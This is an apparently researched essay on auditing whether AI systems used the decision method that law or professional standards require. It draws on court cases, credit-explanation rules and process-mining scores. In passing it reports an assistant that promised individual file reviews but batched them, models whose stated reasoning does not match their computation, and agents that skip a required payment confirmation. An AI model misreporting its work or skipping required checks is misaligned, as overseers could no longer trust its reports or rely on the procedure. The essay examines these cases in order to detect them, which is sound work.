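# Auditing whether an AI used the method that law or professional standards require

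## Why some professions require a method and not only an answer

In some fields, a law, professional standard or validated protocol specifies how a practitioner must reach a decision. A benefits officer works through numbered statutory steps, and an actuary builds a rate from specified data in a specified sequence. Such a procedure is called a *prescribed method*, and it is required whatever the result. A language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) can reach the right answer another way and then write out the required steps as if it had followed them. An audit of method tries to establish whether the required procedure produced the answer. The same difficulty can arise without AI, as it did in a recent Australian case.

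### A correct debt from an incorrect method

Matthew Chaplin worked casual shifts at a grocery store in 2014 and 2015 while receiving youth allowance, an Australian benefit that can shrink as the recipient's income grows. The law at the time counted each amount of income in the fortnight in which the person "first earned, derived or received" it. Chaplin's payslips gave weekly totals but not the days he had worked, and his Monday-to-Sunday working weeks did not line up with the benefit fortnights, which ran from Thursday to Wednesday. He had also reported his net pay when the rules required gross. In 2019 the government sent him notice of a debt of $911.98.

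A tribunal later put the debt at $806.16. It reasoned that Chaplin earned each week's pay on the Sunday that ended the week, which was an error of law because he earned it on the days he worked. In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), the High Court of Australia held that if a decision-maker cannot establish when someone earned an amount, the amount counts in the fortnight the person received it. That method also gives $806.16. The court called the tribunal's error "immaterial" and dismissed Chaplin's appeal.

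The two methods agree because of Chaplin's pay schedule. Whenever a working week straddled two benefit fortnights, its Sunday and the following Thursday, when he was paid, both fell in the later one. For the week of 4 to 10 August 2014, he received $473.55 on 14 August, and both the Sunday and the payday belong to the fortnight that began on 7 August. If the store had paid him a week later, on 21 August, the court's method would have moved the money into the next fortnight, but the tribunal's would not.

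Chaplin lost nothing by the tribunal's mistake, but the same reasoning puts income in the wrong fortnight for people whose dates fall differently. Such harm can spread widely. For decades, officials used an earlier shortcut called "income apportionment", which spread the total on a payslip evenly over the days it covered, even when those days fell in different benefit fortnights. The law generally did not allow this. Officials calculated Chaplin's original debt this way, according to Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026), and it was $105.82 higher than the figure the High Court let stand.

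The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that about 5.5 million debts, held at some time by around 3 million people, may have the same defect. Officials sampled 970 debts and found signs that about 63% were affected. The median change on recalculation was under $100; roughly two thirds of the debts went down and one third went up. Many of the original figures were therefore nearly right, and nobody can identify the wrong ones without reviewing each file by hand. Legal Aid NSW adds that the state can demand repayment many years later, when people may no longer have the records they need to respond. The government now offers up to $600 for each eligible debt, as the Department of Social Services (2026) announced after the judgment.

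### Why rule-makers prescribe a method

A person who disagrees with a decision needs something specific to object to. Because Chaplin was given the steps, he could point to the Sunday instead of saying only that the total looked too high. European data protection law protects this interest directly. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of the resulting judgment, the company responsible must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand and challenge the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the outcome may help. The word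 "actually" is important for AI because a customer who receives a description of some other procedure will challenge steps that never took place.

Some professions also require a method so that results can be compared. A federal court in California wrote in *King v. Astrue* (2011) that the US rules on disability benefits prescribe five steps "to encourage uniformity in decision making". *IFRS 15*, the IFRS Foundation's international standard on when a company may record revenue, lists comparability across industries and countries among its purposes. If a company invented its own method, its revenue figure might be defensible, but investors could not tell whether a gap between that figure and another company's came from sales or from bookkeeping.

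In medicine, the argument for requiring a method is usually that researchers have tested the approved procedure on patients and measured the outcomes, while nobody has tested a doctor's improvised alternative. Roy, Verschuren and colleagues (2006), in *Appropriateness of diagnostic management and outcomes of suspected pulmonary embolism*, followed 1,529 emergency patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung. Among those not treated with blood thinners, 5 of 418 (1.2%) had a clot in the next three months when doctors had followed guideline criteria, compared with 39 of 506 (7.7%) when doctors had not. The study was observational, and doctors departed from the guidelines more often with older patients and those with heart failure, so differences between the patients may explain some of the gap. After statistical adjustment, the odds of a clot were still about four times as high when doctors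 had not followed the criteria, though the margin of error was wide (1.45 to 12.7 times).

*A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation*, the plan for a trial of a Canadian neck-injury rule, notes that many clinical rules do badly when researchers try them on a new population. This can happen because the original statistics fitted the first group of patients too closely, or because the disease is more or less common in the new place. A hospital can therefore claim the benefit of validation only if it uses the rule that researchers tested, on patients like those in the study.

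The last reason is that a shortcut can fail in unusual cases. A sound method works from the facts that matter, while a shortcut may work from facts that usually accompany them. The tribunal's Sunday, for example, was harmless on Chaplin's calendar but would be wrong on others. This argument has limits, because a procedure fixed in advance can also fail on a case its drafters never imagined, which is partly why some fields let practitioners depart from it.

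### Four fields, and how binding the method is in each

**Legal and benefit decisions** have some of the strictest requirements on method. For US disability claims, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Evaluation of disability in general* (2025) sets out five steps "that we follow in a set order", and the Social Security Administration's staff manual (2024) repeats the requirement. In benefit law, the method can even help to define the right answer. The High Court of Australia held that the Australian rate calculator "is framed in terms of a process", a set of instructions to a decision-maker who has to form opinions along the way. It rejected a dissenting lower-court judge's view that the calculator yields a "single correct answer" that does not vary with the available evidence. The court still let a decision stand when the tribunal had broken the calculator's instructions, because following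 them would have led to the same decision.

**Clinical decision rules** combine a few findings from a patient's history, examination or simple tests into a recommendation. The Wells score for a clot in the lung, for instance, adds up points and treats a clot as likely if the total is above 4. Most such rules are advisory. NICE, which publishes the guideline covering the score in England, expects clinicians to take its recommendations fully into account but states that "it is not mandatory to apply" them. *The use of clinical decision rules for pulmonary embolism* found that a third of the lung scans for suspected clots at one hospital did not follow the rules. A rule becomes binding when a hospital adopts it as protocol or a payer makes it a condition of payment, so an auditor first has to find the protocol or payment terms that require it.

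Accounting standards get their force from company and securities law. The European Commission brought IFRS 15 into EU law by regulation. In the United States, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Form, order, and terminology* (2010), accounts filed with the securities regulator are presumed misleading or inaccurate if they depart from accepted accounting principles, unless the regulator has provided otherwise. The text of the rule as of August 2026 applies this presumption "despite footnote or other disclosures", so a company cannot make up for using a wrong method by disclosing it in a note.

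Actuarial work mixes fixed steps with a lot of judgement. Many US states pay private health plans a set amount per member under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The eCFR's *Rate development standards*, a binding federal rule, requires states setting those amounts to follow listed steps "in an appropriate order" or explain why they do not apply. The steps start from data on past use and prices, normally from the three most recent complete years, then add trends, administrative costs and various adjustments. Much of the rest depends on judging what is "reasonable" or "generally accepted", so two competent actuaries could follow every step and still reach different rates.

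### How a language model reaches an answer

A language model is a program that calculates, from the text so far, how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The resulting model is very capable, but a statute affects its calculation only through what training left in those numbers or through text that a person or other software gives it. Nothing in the basic process forces the model to go through the statute's steps.

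Models often write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Writing the steps down can help because each one becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. But the chain of thought is still output, and it may leave out things that determined the answer.

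A model can also act through software by making a *tool call*, which is a structured request, for example to open a file or run a calculation. The surrounding program carries out the request, returns the result, and can keep its own record of what happened. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open each file individually. The assistant agrees, then issues one batched call that summarises all fifty files. The record of tool calls shows that the assistant did not do what it promised in the conversation.

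A model can reach the right answer without using the prescribed method, and any other route that gives the same answer as the method in most cases is a *shortcut*. One shortcut is to recall memorised text. The triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 is common in textbooks, so a model may have seen its perimeter often enough in training to produce "30 cm" without doing any geometry. Another is to rely on a correlated feature. If successful disability claims in past files usually came with a long specialist's report, a model could predict success from the report's length and ignore what the specialist wrote.

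A shortcut can also be part of the real rule. NICE's visual summary of the Wells score gives 1.5 points for a heart rate above 100, 1.5 for recent surgery, 1 for coughing up blood and 1 for cancer. Suppose a model has learned every item except cancer. It will correctly classify every patient without cancer and many patients with it. But a patient with these four findings and no others scores 5, which is classified as "clot likely", while the incomplete rule gives 4, which is classified as "clot unlikely".

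Barez and colleagues recount a case in which a model's description of its method did not match its computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, added 36 and 59, part of its internal computation resembled a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook procedure of adding digits and carrying the one. The sum was correct, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

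### The audit problem

Two systems can give the same answer on every ordinary case while using different methods. For example, if one system applies the whole Wells score and another leaves out the cancer item, their answers and measured accuracy will be identical on a set of patients without cancer. Their results can distinguish them only on a *divergent case*, where the prescribed method and the shortcut give different answers.

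Ordinary accuracy testing is poor at finding such cases. If they make up a share *d* of the caseload, a random sample of *n* cases contains none of them with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With one divergent case in every hundred, a sample of 100 misses them all about 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time. Even when a sample includes one, it may look like a stray error in a system that is 99% accurate. In an opinion piece on legal AI, the barristers' chambers No5 makes the related complaint that a lawyer can't tell from averages over many outputs whether a particular answer is sound.

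Sometimes two methods give the same result in every case, as the tribunal's method and the court's method did on Chaplin's pay calendar. Testing only the results cannot then distinguish the methods. Whether the difference still matters depends on the rule. The rule may require only the correct result, adequate written reasons, reasons that actually produced the decision, or the judgement of a named professional.

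An auditor has four kinds of evidence. The model's written reasoning describes steps that may not match what determined the answer. Tests on chosen cases, especially those where different rules give different answers, show which rule the answers follow. Examining the model's internals, the numerical activity between input and output, can sometimes identify the computation behind an answer. Logs kept by the surrounding software record which files the system opened and which calculations it ran as code.

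## What the rule demands: recorded reasons or the reasons that produced the decision

Before gathering evidence, an auditor has to work out what the rule requires, because that determines what counts as proof. Under an *outcome requirement*, the result must be the one the method would give. Under a *record requirement*, the decision-maker must write down adequate reasons that follow the method. Under a *causal requirement*, the method must actually have produced the decision. Under a *responsibility requirement*, a named, qualified person must have exercised the judgement.

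Suppose a model recommends approving a disability claim because the specialist's report is long. It then writes out the five statutory steps correctly, and an official signs the decision without reading the file. If the claimant does qualify, the decision meets an outcome requirement, and the written steps may meet a record requirement. The decision fails a causal requirement because the report's length determined the answer, and it fails a responsibility requirement because the official exercised no judgement. One rule can impose several of these requirements. Courts drew most of these distinctions in disputes about human decision-makers, long before language models existed.

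### Correct results and recorded reasons

US appeals courts apply an outcome requirement to lower courts. They uphold a correct judgment even if the judge gave a wrong reason for it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) explains that it would be wasteful to send a case back just to reach the same result on a ground the appeals court can supply itself. Matthew Chaplin's debt stood for a similar reason: the tribunal had departed from the prescribed process, but the correct process gave the same figure. An auditor should therefore separate the question of whether someone broke a rule from the question of whether a court would undo the decision because of it.

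The rule is stricter for US government agencies, and *Chenery* is the leading case. While the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's officers, directors and controlling shareholders bought 12,407 of its roughly 159,000 preferred shares. Under the final plan, other preferred shareholders would receive shares in the new company with a book value much higher than the price the insiders had paid. The SEC approved the plan only on condition that the insiders give up their shares for the purchase price plus 4% interest. It reasoned that courts already forbade managers to trade in this way, even honestly and at a fair price.

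The Supreme Court found that courts had no such rule. The SEC then defended its order by arguing instead that its long experience had shown how much control managers have over the timing of a reorganisation. The Court accepted that the SEC could have made such a policy judgement, but the SEC had not made one when it issued the order. The Court would assess the order only on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". Congress had given the policy judgement to the SEC, so a court could not make it for the SEC.

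Justice Black objected in dissent that the ruling merely required the SEC "to use more words". Later events partly supported him. The SEC ruled against the insiders again for new reasons, and in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court let that decision stand. The result was the same, but this time the agency had to adopt the policy openly and defend it. Legislators do not face even this requirement. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal laws on grounds Congress never stated.

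Under *Chenery*, it matters when an AI system's explanation was produced. If an agency asks a model to justify a decision only after someone challenges it, the answer looks like the late justification that the Court refused to consider. A chain of thought saved with the original decision avoids that problem, but it may still describe steps that did not determine the answer. Ping's *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* relies on the case to argue that a model's explanations need "fidelity to the actual reasoning process". That argument goes further than the judgment. Nobody suggested that the SEC had concealed its real reasons, so the Court did not have to decide what happens when the recorded reasons are not the real ones.

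### Who decided, and for what reasons

A series of cases about livestock dealers in Kansas City shows how a responsibility requirement works. A federal statute required a "full hearing" before the Secretary of Agriculture could cap the dealers' fees. The dealers alleged that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or their arguments, relying instead on conversations with staff. An acting secretary had heard the oral argument but did not make the decision. The order stated that the whole record had received "careful consideration."

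In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that such a recital is not conclusive, because otherwise an official could satisfy the statute "by mere assertion". The dealers were entitled to try to prove their allegation. "The one who decides must hear," the Court wrote, but it let assistants collect, sift and analyse the evidence. A model that summarises a file could plausibly do the same work as an assistant. An official who signs the model's conclusion without considering the evidence or the arguments would not meet the requirement. The Court required a hearing "in a substantial sense" but did not say how much an official must read.

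A breach is hard to prove, however. By the time the dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the dealers had questioned the Secretary in court about how he studied the record and whom he consulted. The Court ruled that this questioning should never have happened. It compared the Secretary to a judge, whom litigants may not question about how he reached a judgment, and said that both "are assumed to be men of conscience and intellectual discipline". The rule restrains courts and does not stop an agency from examining its own procedures. An agency that expects a challenge has good reason to record at the time what its officials opened, read and changed.

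Courts sometimes look behind the stated reasons. In 2018 the US Commerce Secretary decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in voting. But more than 12,000 pages of internal documents and later testimony showed that the Secretary had begun working on the question about a week after taking office. His policy director, who did not know why he wanted it, saw his job as finding "the best rationale" and approached two other government bodies without success. Commerce staff then contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the data.

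In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2019) concluded that the Commerce Secretary's only stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, to help enforce voting-rights law, "seems to have been contrived". It sent the decision back to the agency without holding that the question itself was unlawful. The Court also said that an agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated ones, and that judges should inquire into an official's thinking only on a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

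Even this limited inquiry is disputed. Justice Thomas, joined by two colleagues, wrote that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate explanation. He feared that political opponents would turn every policy dispute into a search for hidden motives. *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* (Murray, 2020) argues that the decision was wrong and that, on its best reading, the statute governing US agencies does not forbid pretextual explanations.

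US administrative law mostly imposes a record requirement and approaches a causal one only when the stated reason appears to be fabricated. It's unclear which requirement would apply to an AI system's explanation. A model may write out statutory steps that had no effect on its answer, which resembles the census case because the stated reason did not produce the decision. But the evidence in that case showed people searching for a justification, and a court might treat an unintended mismatch differently.

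### When a wrong step changes the result

Criminal sentencing provides a clearer causal test. Federal judges in the United States consult guidelines that set a range of months in prison based on the offence and the defendant's criminal record. The guidelines are advisory, so a judge may go outside the range, but under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gall v. United States* (2007), the judge must begin by calculating it correctly, and a miscalculation is a "significant procedural error". Brian Gall's range was 30 to 37 months in prison for his part in a drug conspiracy that he had left years earlier. The judge gave him 36 months of probation, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had started from the correct range and explained the departure.

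An appeals court may still overlook an error that made no difference, which lawyers call a *harmless error*. *USA v. Jaime Ibarra-Luna* (2010), a federal appeals judgment from the Fifth Circuit, shows how demanding this test can be. Ibarra had pleaded guilty to re-entering the country illegally. The trial judge gave too much weight to an earlier drug conviction and therefore used a sentencing range of 12 to 18 months, when the correct range was 6 to 12. The judge thought even 18 months was too short, partly because Ibarra had also killed a man and might serve only half of a 22-year state sentence for it, so he imposed 36 months.

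The judge had used a sentencing range of 12 to 18 months when the correct range was 6 to 12. The government had to show that he would have imposed the same sentence, for the same reasons, without that mistake. It could easily show that his reasons would have been the same, because a judge who finds 12 to 18 months too short will also find 6 to 12 months too short. But the judge never said how he had chosen 36 months, and the appeals court noticed that it was exactly double the top of the wrong range. If he had reached it by doubling, the correct range would have given him 24. The court sent the case back for a new sentence.

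The Fifth Circuit could only infer from the transcript what the judge would have done. With a model, an auditor can correct the range, leave the rest of the file unchanged and see whether the recommendation changes. If it stays at 36 months over repeated runs, the mistake probably had little influence on that case. The auditor would need the model version and instructions used for the original decision, since an updated system may behave differently.

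Courts do not scrutinize every breach this closely. In the census case, the Supreme Court said that if the Secretary had put information in the wrong report to Congress, the error would "surely be harmless" because Congress had received the information anyway. Whether an error matters depends partly on the purpose of the requirement. A reporting duty has served its purpose once the information arrives, but a sentencing range is supposed to influence the sentence the judge chooses.

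### Credit decisions and accurate explanations

Lending rules often let the company choose its method but require it to describe that method truthfully. The reasons it gives the customer must be the ones that produced the decision.

The Austrian phone-contract dispute concerned this kind of duty. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had carried out the automated credit assessment. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, the customer's credit score was good. Describing how the company calculated a good score would not explain why she failed the credit check and was refused. An Austrian court found that the company had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the EU's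 top court, the CJEU, what the company must do in practice. The resulting judgment, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), lists verifying the accuracy of the information provided among its subjects.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that neither a complex mathematical formula nor an algorithm meets this duty. The Court reasoned that bare disclosure of an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. A customer who receives a formula still has to work out which of her details counted against her. The problem is worse with a language model, where the equivalent disclosure would be billions of numbers that even specialists cannot read as a procedure.

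If a company objects that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets, the court held that it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot set a general rule that denies customers access to such material. An auditor working in the EU should therefore not stop seeking an explanation just because a supplier claims confidentiality.

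In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. According to legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, Congress wanted applicants to learn, for example, that a recent job change was the problem. As of August 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose the real factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant doesn't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

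The interpretation also describes acceptable ways to find the main reasons in a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the minimum. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of residence, where those people average 30, and 25 points for income, where they average 28. The gaps are 20 and 3, so length of residence is the reason to give. The lender does not have to explain how or why length of residence lowered the score.

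If a lender uses a scorecard followed by a person's review, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. An applicant who passes the scorecard and is then turned down by a loan officer must receive the loan officer's reasons, even if the scorecard considered the same factors. A lender that uses a language model to write the letters could break this rule with a reason that sounds sensible. For example, a model working only from the application might cite high debt when the scoring system never counted debt or the loan officer refused for something else. Under the instructions for the regulation's sample forms, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, ticking a reason on a printed list is also not enough if the lender did not actually use that factor.

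*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act creates a newer right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision that seriously affects someone on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that the high-risk category includes systems for assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The affected person is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. An organisation that says its model "only advised" is making a factual claim about that role, which an auditor can compare with how often staff departed from the model's advice.

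Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it may be delayed for some systems. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the amending law left the Act's general starting date unchanged but postponed individual obligations and certain categories of system. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists a grace period for the related duty to inform people under Article 26(11). Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, an auditor should get legal advice on whether people can already use it for the system in question. The GDPR duty applies in the meantime.

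### Should AI meet the same standard as people?

If a rule does not say whether the recorded reasons must be the ones that produced the decision, how to interpret it depends on how closely AI resembles a human decision-maker. People also misreport their reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the rightmost pair far more often than the leftmost. When asked why, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

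The law generally tolerates a gap between the recorded reasons and the real ones. If a judge dislikes a defendant's manner but writes a sound opinion, an appeals court reviews the opinion. Supporters of equal treatment argue that the same should apply to AI, because a reader can check each written step against the evidence and the statute, whatever process produced the text. A stricter test for AI might return decisions to officials whose thinking is no easier to inspect. Murray's position would strengthen the argument, because if an official may lawfully give a reason he knows is not the real one, it is hard to see why an unintended gap between a model's stated and actual reasons should be worse.

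Opponents reply that the courts' restraint rests on assumptions about people. The 1941 *Morgan* judgment presumed that officials have conscience and intellectual discipline, and it was also concerned with the respect courts owe to other branches of government. Neither consideration applies to software. Writing reasons also takes a person some effort, and a judge who cannot justify a decision in writing may change it. A model can produce a fluent justification for either result in seconds, so a good justification is weak evidence of how it reached the answer.

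A convincing explanation can be weaker evidence that the prescribed method was used when a model writes it than when a person does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor initially thinks a decision-maker is equally likely to have used the method or a shortcut, and that decision-makers who use the method write convincing reasons 99% of the time. If people who take the shortcut write convincing reasons 60% of the time, a convincing explanation raises the probability that a person used the method from 50% to about 62%. If a model writes them 95% of the time after a shortcut, the probability rises only to about 51%.

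A shortcut is also a greater concern when one model decides every case. Suppose 100 officials each decide 1,000 cases, and one of them uses a shortcut that fails in 2% of cases. That official makes 20 errors, and colleagues who decide similar cases differently may expose the problem. If one model uses the same shortcut to decide all 100,000 cases, it makes 2,000 errors, and there are no colleagues' decisions to compare with its own. The people checking its work may also miss the problem. Ping warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to an automated system, and considers it especially risky when the system gives plausible explanations that do not match its real reasons.

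Those who favour equal treatment can answer that people also share shortcuts, as Australian officials did with income apportionment. A repeated flaw is also easier to find and correct. An auditor can give a model the same file a thousand times with one fact changed, whereas an official would remember the file from the first reading.

This last point is persuasive, but it supports testing the model more than trusting what it writes. The stockings experiment is evidence that people explain themselves badly, which is no reason to believe a model's explanations. For a record requirement, an auditor can reasonably judge a model's written reasons as they would an official's, provided the reasons date from the decision. For a causal requirement, written reasons are weak evidence whether they come from a model or a person, and the auditor should ask for tests that are practical with a model and mostly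 impossible with a person.

### Matching the evidence to the requirement

A rule's wording usually gives some indication of which requirement applies. Phrases such as "actually considered" or "actually applied" point to a causal requirement, while a duty to document or state reasons may involve only the record. A duty to hold a hearing, or a duty placed on a particular official, suggests a responsibility requirement. If the wording is unclear, the auditor should report which reading they used, because evidence that is enough under one reading may not be enough under another.

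| Requirement | Example | Evidence needed | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A US appeals court reviewing a lower court's judgment | Independent recalculation of results, including unusual cases | A well-written explanation |
| Record | A US agency defending an order in court | Reasons dating from the decision that apply each required step to the facts of the case | A correct result, or reasons written after a challenge |
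| Causal | A US lender telling an applicant why it refused credit | Tests that change one fact or step at a time, logs of the calculation and, where possible, evidence from the model's internals | The model's own account of its reasoning |
| Responsibility | A US official setting fees after a "full hearing" | Records of who decided, what evidence and arguments they considered, and whether they could and did depart from the model's advice | A signature, or a statement that the official considered everything |

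## Writing the required procedure as steps that can be checked

An auditor who knows what a rule requires still needs a list of steps to compare with what the system did. Statutes and professional standards rarely provide a usable list, so someone has to write a *specification*, a version of the procedure precise enough that two people checking the same record would usually reach the same verdict.

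Debt collection calls are a useful example because the law controls the order of the conversation. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a voice agent for such calls in Thailand. Under Thai law, a collector who reaches someone other than the debtor may ask only where to contact the debtor. A collector who reaches the debtor must give their own name, the creditor's name and the amount owed. An agent could give all the required information and still break the law by revealing the debt before confirming who is listening.

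### What a specification contains

For each step, the specification should state what information the system needs, what it may not use, when the step happens, what ends or diverts the procedure, which departures the rule allows, and what record the step leaves. The table gives these details for the moment when the agent tells the customer the balance.

| Part of the specification | Entry for "tell the customer the balance" |
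|---|---|
| Required inputs | A confirmed identity, and the balance from the creditor's records |
| Forbidden inputs | A balance that the model guessed or carried over from another call |
| Order | After the identity check |
| Exit conditions | If the person is not the debtor, ask only where to reach the debtor |
| Permitted departures | Answer a customer's question first, then return to the same point |
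| Trace | Timed entries for the identity check, the account lookup and the sentence spoken |

The Thai system turns part of this into conditions on its software. The agent cannot look up the account until the caller confirms their name. It must look up the account before disclosing the balance, and it can do so only once per call. An *action log*, the surrounding software's record of what the system did, can then show whether these steps happened in that order.

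Whoever fills in such a table has to make choices that the rule-maker left open. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers separately wrote software to enforce speed limits, using the recorded speeds from one hour-long commute. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide, for instance, whether consecutive readings above the limit were one offence or many. A specification should therefore record each such choice and the wording it is based on, so that a lawyer can dispute the choice.

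Engineers often use "must", "should" and "may" to mark how binding each step is. In early trials, Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, found that adding these words alone made almost no difference to model performance. Naming the exact tool for each step, stating the thresholds for decisions and saying what to do in unusual cases did help. Across 12 kinds of business task, rewriting the procedures this way raised one model's rate of correct answers from 61% to 83%. But the clearer text also made it easier to infer the answer without carrying out the steps, and the share of correct answers that came from runs using fewer than half of the expected tools rose from 0.3% to 5.1%.

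### Rules, classifications and judgements

Some steps are arithmetic or apply a fixed rule, such as adding up a Wells score or stopping after two requests for payment. An auditor can repeat these steps with the logged inputs and expect exactly the same result.

Other steps require classifying facts. If the agent asks for the debtor by name and hears "Yeah, who's this?", someone has to decide whether that confirms the person's identity. The log can show that the software recorded a confirmation before it looked up the account, but not whether the person gave one. The auditor can ask several experts to label the same calls without seeing the agent's decision, and check whether the agent agrees with the experts about as often as they agree with one another.

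Raw agreement between two checks can mislead when most cases fall into one category. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared a fixed rule with a second language model acting as judge. Each check decided whether a model's answers about computer code had support in the files that model had opened. The two checks agreed on 77.6% of cases. But the rule found support in 20.9% of answers and the judge in only 6.4%, so two unrelated checks with those rates would agree about 75.4% of the time by chance, mostly by both answering "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here it is (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or about 0.09.

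Open judgements are even harder to check. Competent actuaries can differ over a "reasonable" Medicaid assumption, so disagreement with one expert doesn't establish an error. Audit standards also contain many judgements of this sort. An auditor can check that the relevant facts were in the file and that the stated reasons dealt with them. This is evidence that a person or an AI considered the facts, but not that the conclusion was right.

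These harder steps can make up much of a real procedure. In a representative Thai procedure, software could check only 8 of the 35 rules that supplemented the basic flow of the call. The other 27 were instructions in ordinary prose, so a perfect automated score would not show whether the AI had followed them.

### Comparing a log with the procedure

Researchers had a method for comparing records with procedures long before language models existed. *Process mining* analyzes business processes using the records that computer systems keep of them. One branch, *conformance checking*, compares what happened in each case with what the procedure prescribed (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025, *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*). *A process mining approach for clinical guidelines compliance* applied process mining to hospital records, comparing rectal cancer treatment with a European guideline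 that the researchers had rewritten as conditions, such as a radiotherapy dose between 45 and 54 gray.

The leading technique lines up the logged steps with the permitted sequence that fits them best. A required step that is missing from the log usually costs 1, and so does a logged step that doesn't belong. The total is the *alignment cost*. Fani Sani, van Zelst and van der Aalst (2019), in *Conformance Checking Approximation using Subset Selection and Edit Distance*, convert it into a score called *fitness*:

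fitness = 1 − alignment cost / (length of the log + length of the shortest permitted path)

Here the "log" is the list of steps recorded for one case. The denominator is the total penalty for deleting every logged step and inserting every step of the shortest permitted path, so a log with nothing in common with the procedure scores 0.

Suppose a debt-collection call must follow four steps in order: greet the person (A), check their identity (B), disclose the balance (C) and record the outcome (D). The log shows A-C-D. One required step is missing, which counts as one deviation. The log has three entries and the required path has four, for a total of seven, so fitness is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86.

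| Logged steps | What went wrong | Cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C-D | Nothing | 0 | 1.00 |
| A-B-C | The agent never recorded the outcome | 1 | 0.86 |
| A-C-D | The agent never checked identity | 1 | 0.86 |
| A-C-B-D | The agent checked identity after disclosing the balance | 2 | 0.75 |

Forgetting some paperwork gets the same score as disclosing a debt to someone who may be a stranger. Checking identity too late scores worse than never checking it, because the formula counts one error for the missing step and another for the misplaced one. The same error also lowers the score less in a longer procedure. If there were 20 required steps and the agent skipped only the identity check, fitness would be 1 − 1/39, or about 0.97.

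### Separate tests for critical steps

One response is to penalize errors more heavily at the steps that matter most. Fani Sani and colleagues allow for different penalties, and *Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement* reports that some studies of medical guidelines weight steps by clinical significance. If skipping the identity check carries a penalty of 10 and every other error a penalty of 1, the call logged as A-C-D scores only about 0.38. But if 10 calls in 1,000 skip the check and the rest are perfect, the average score is still above 0.99.

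*Beyond Task Success* (Huang, Chua and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models in payment software on 90,000 tasks and found that ten of them sometimes skipped a required user confirmation before processing a payment, when users gave direct commands such as "Process my payment". The paper's score compares the handoffs between parts of the system with the expected ones. A run that skips confirmation makes eight of the ten expected handoffs and no unexpected ones, so it scores 88.9%.

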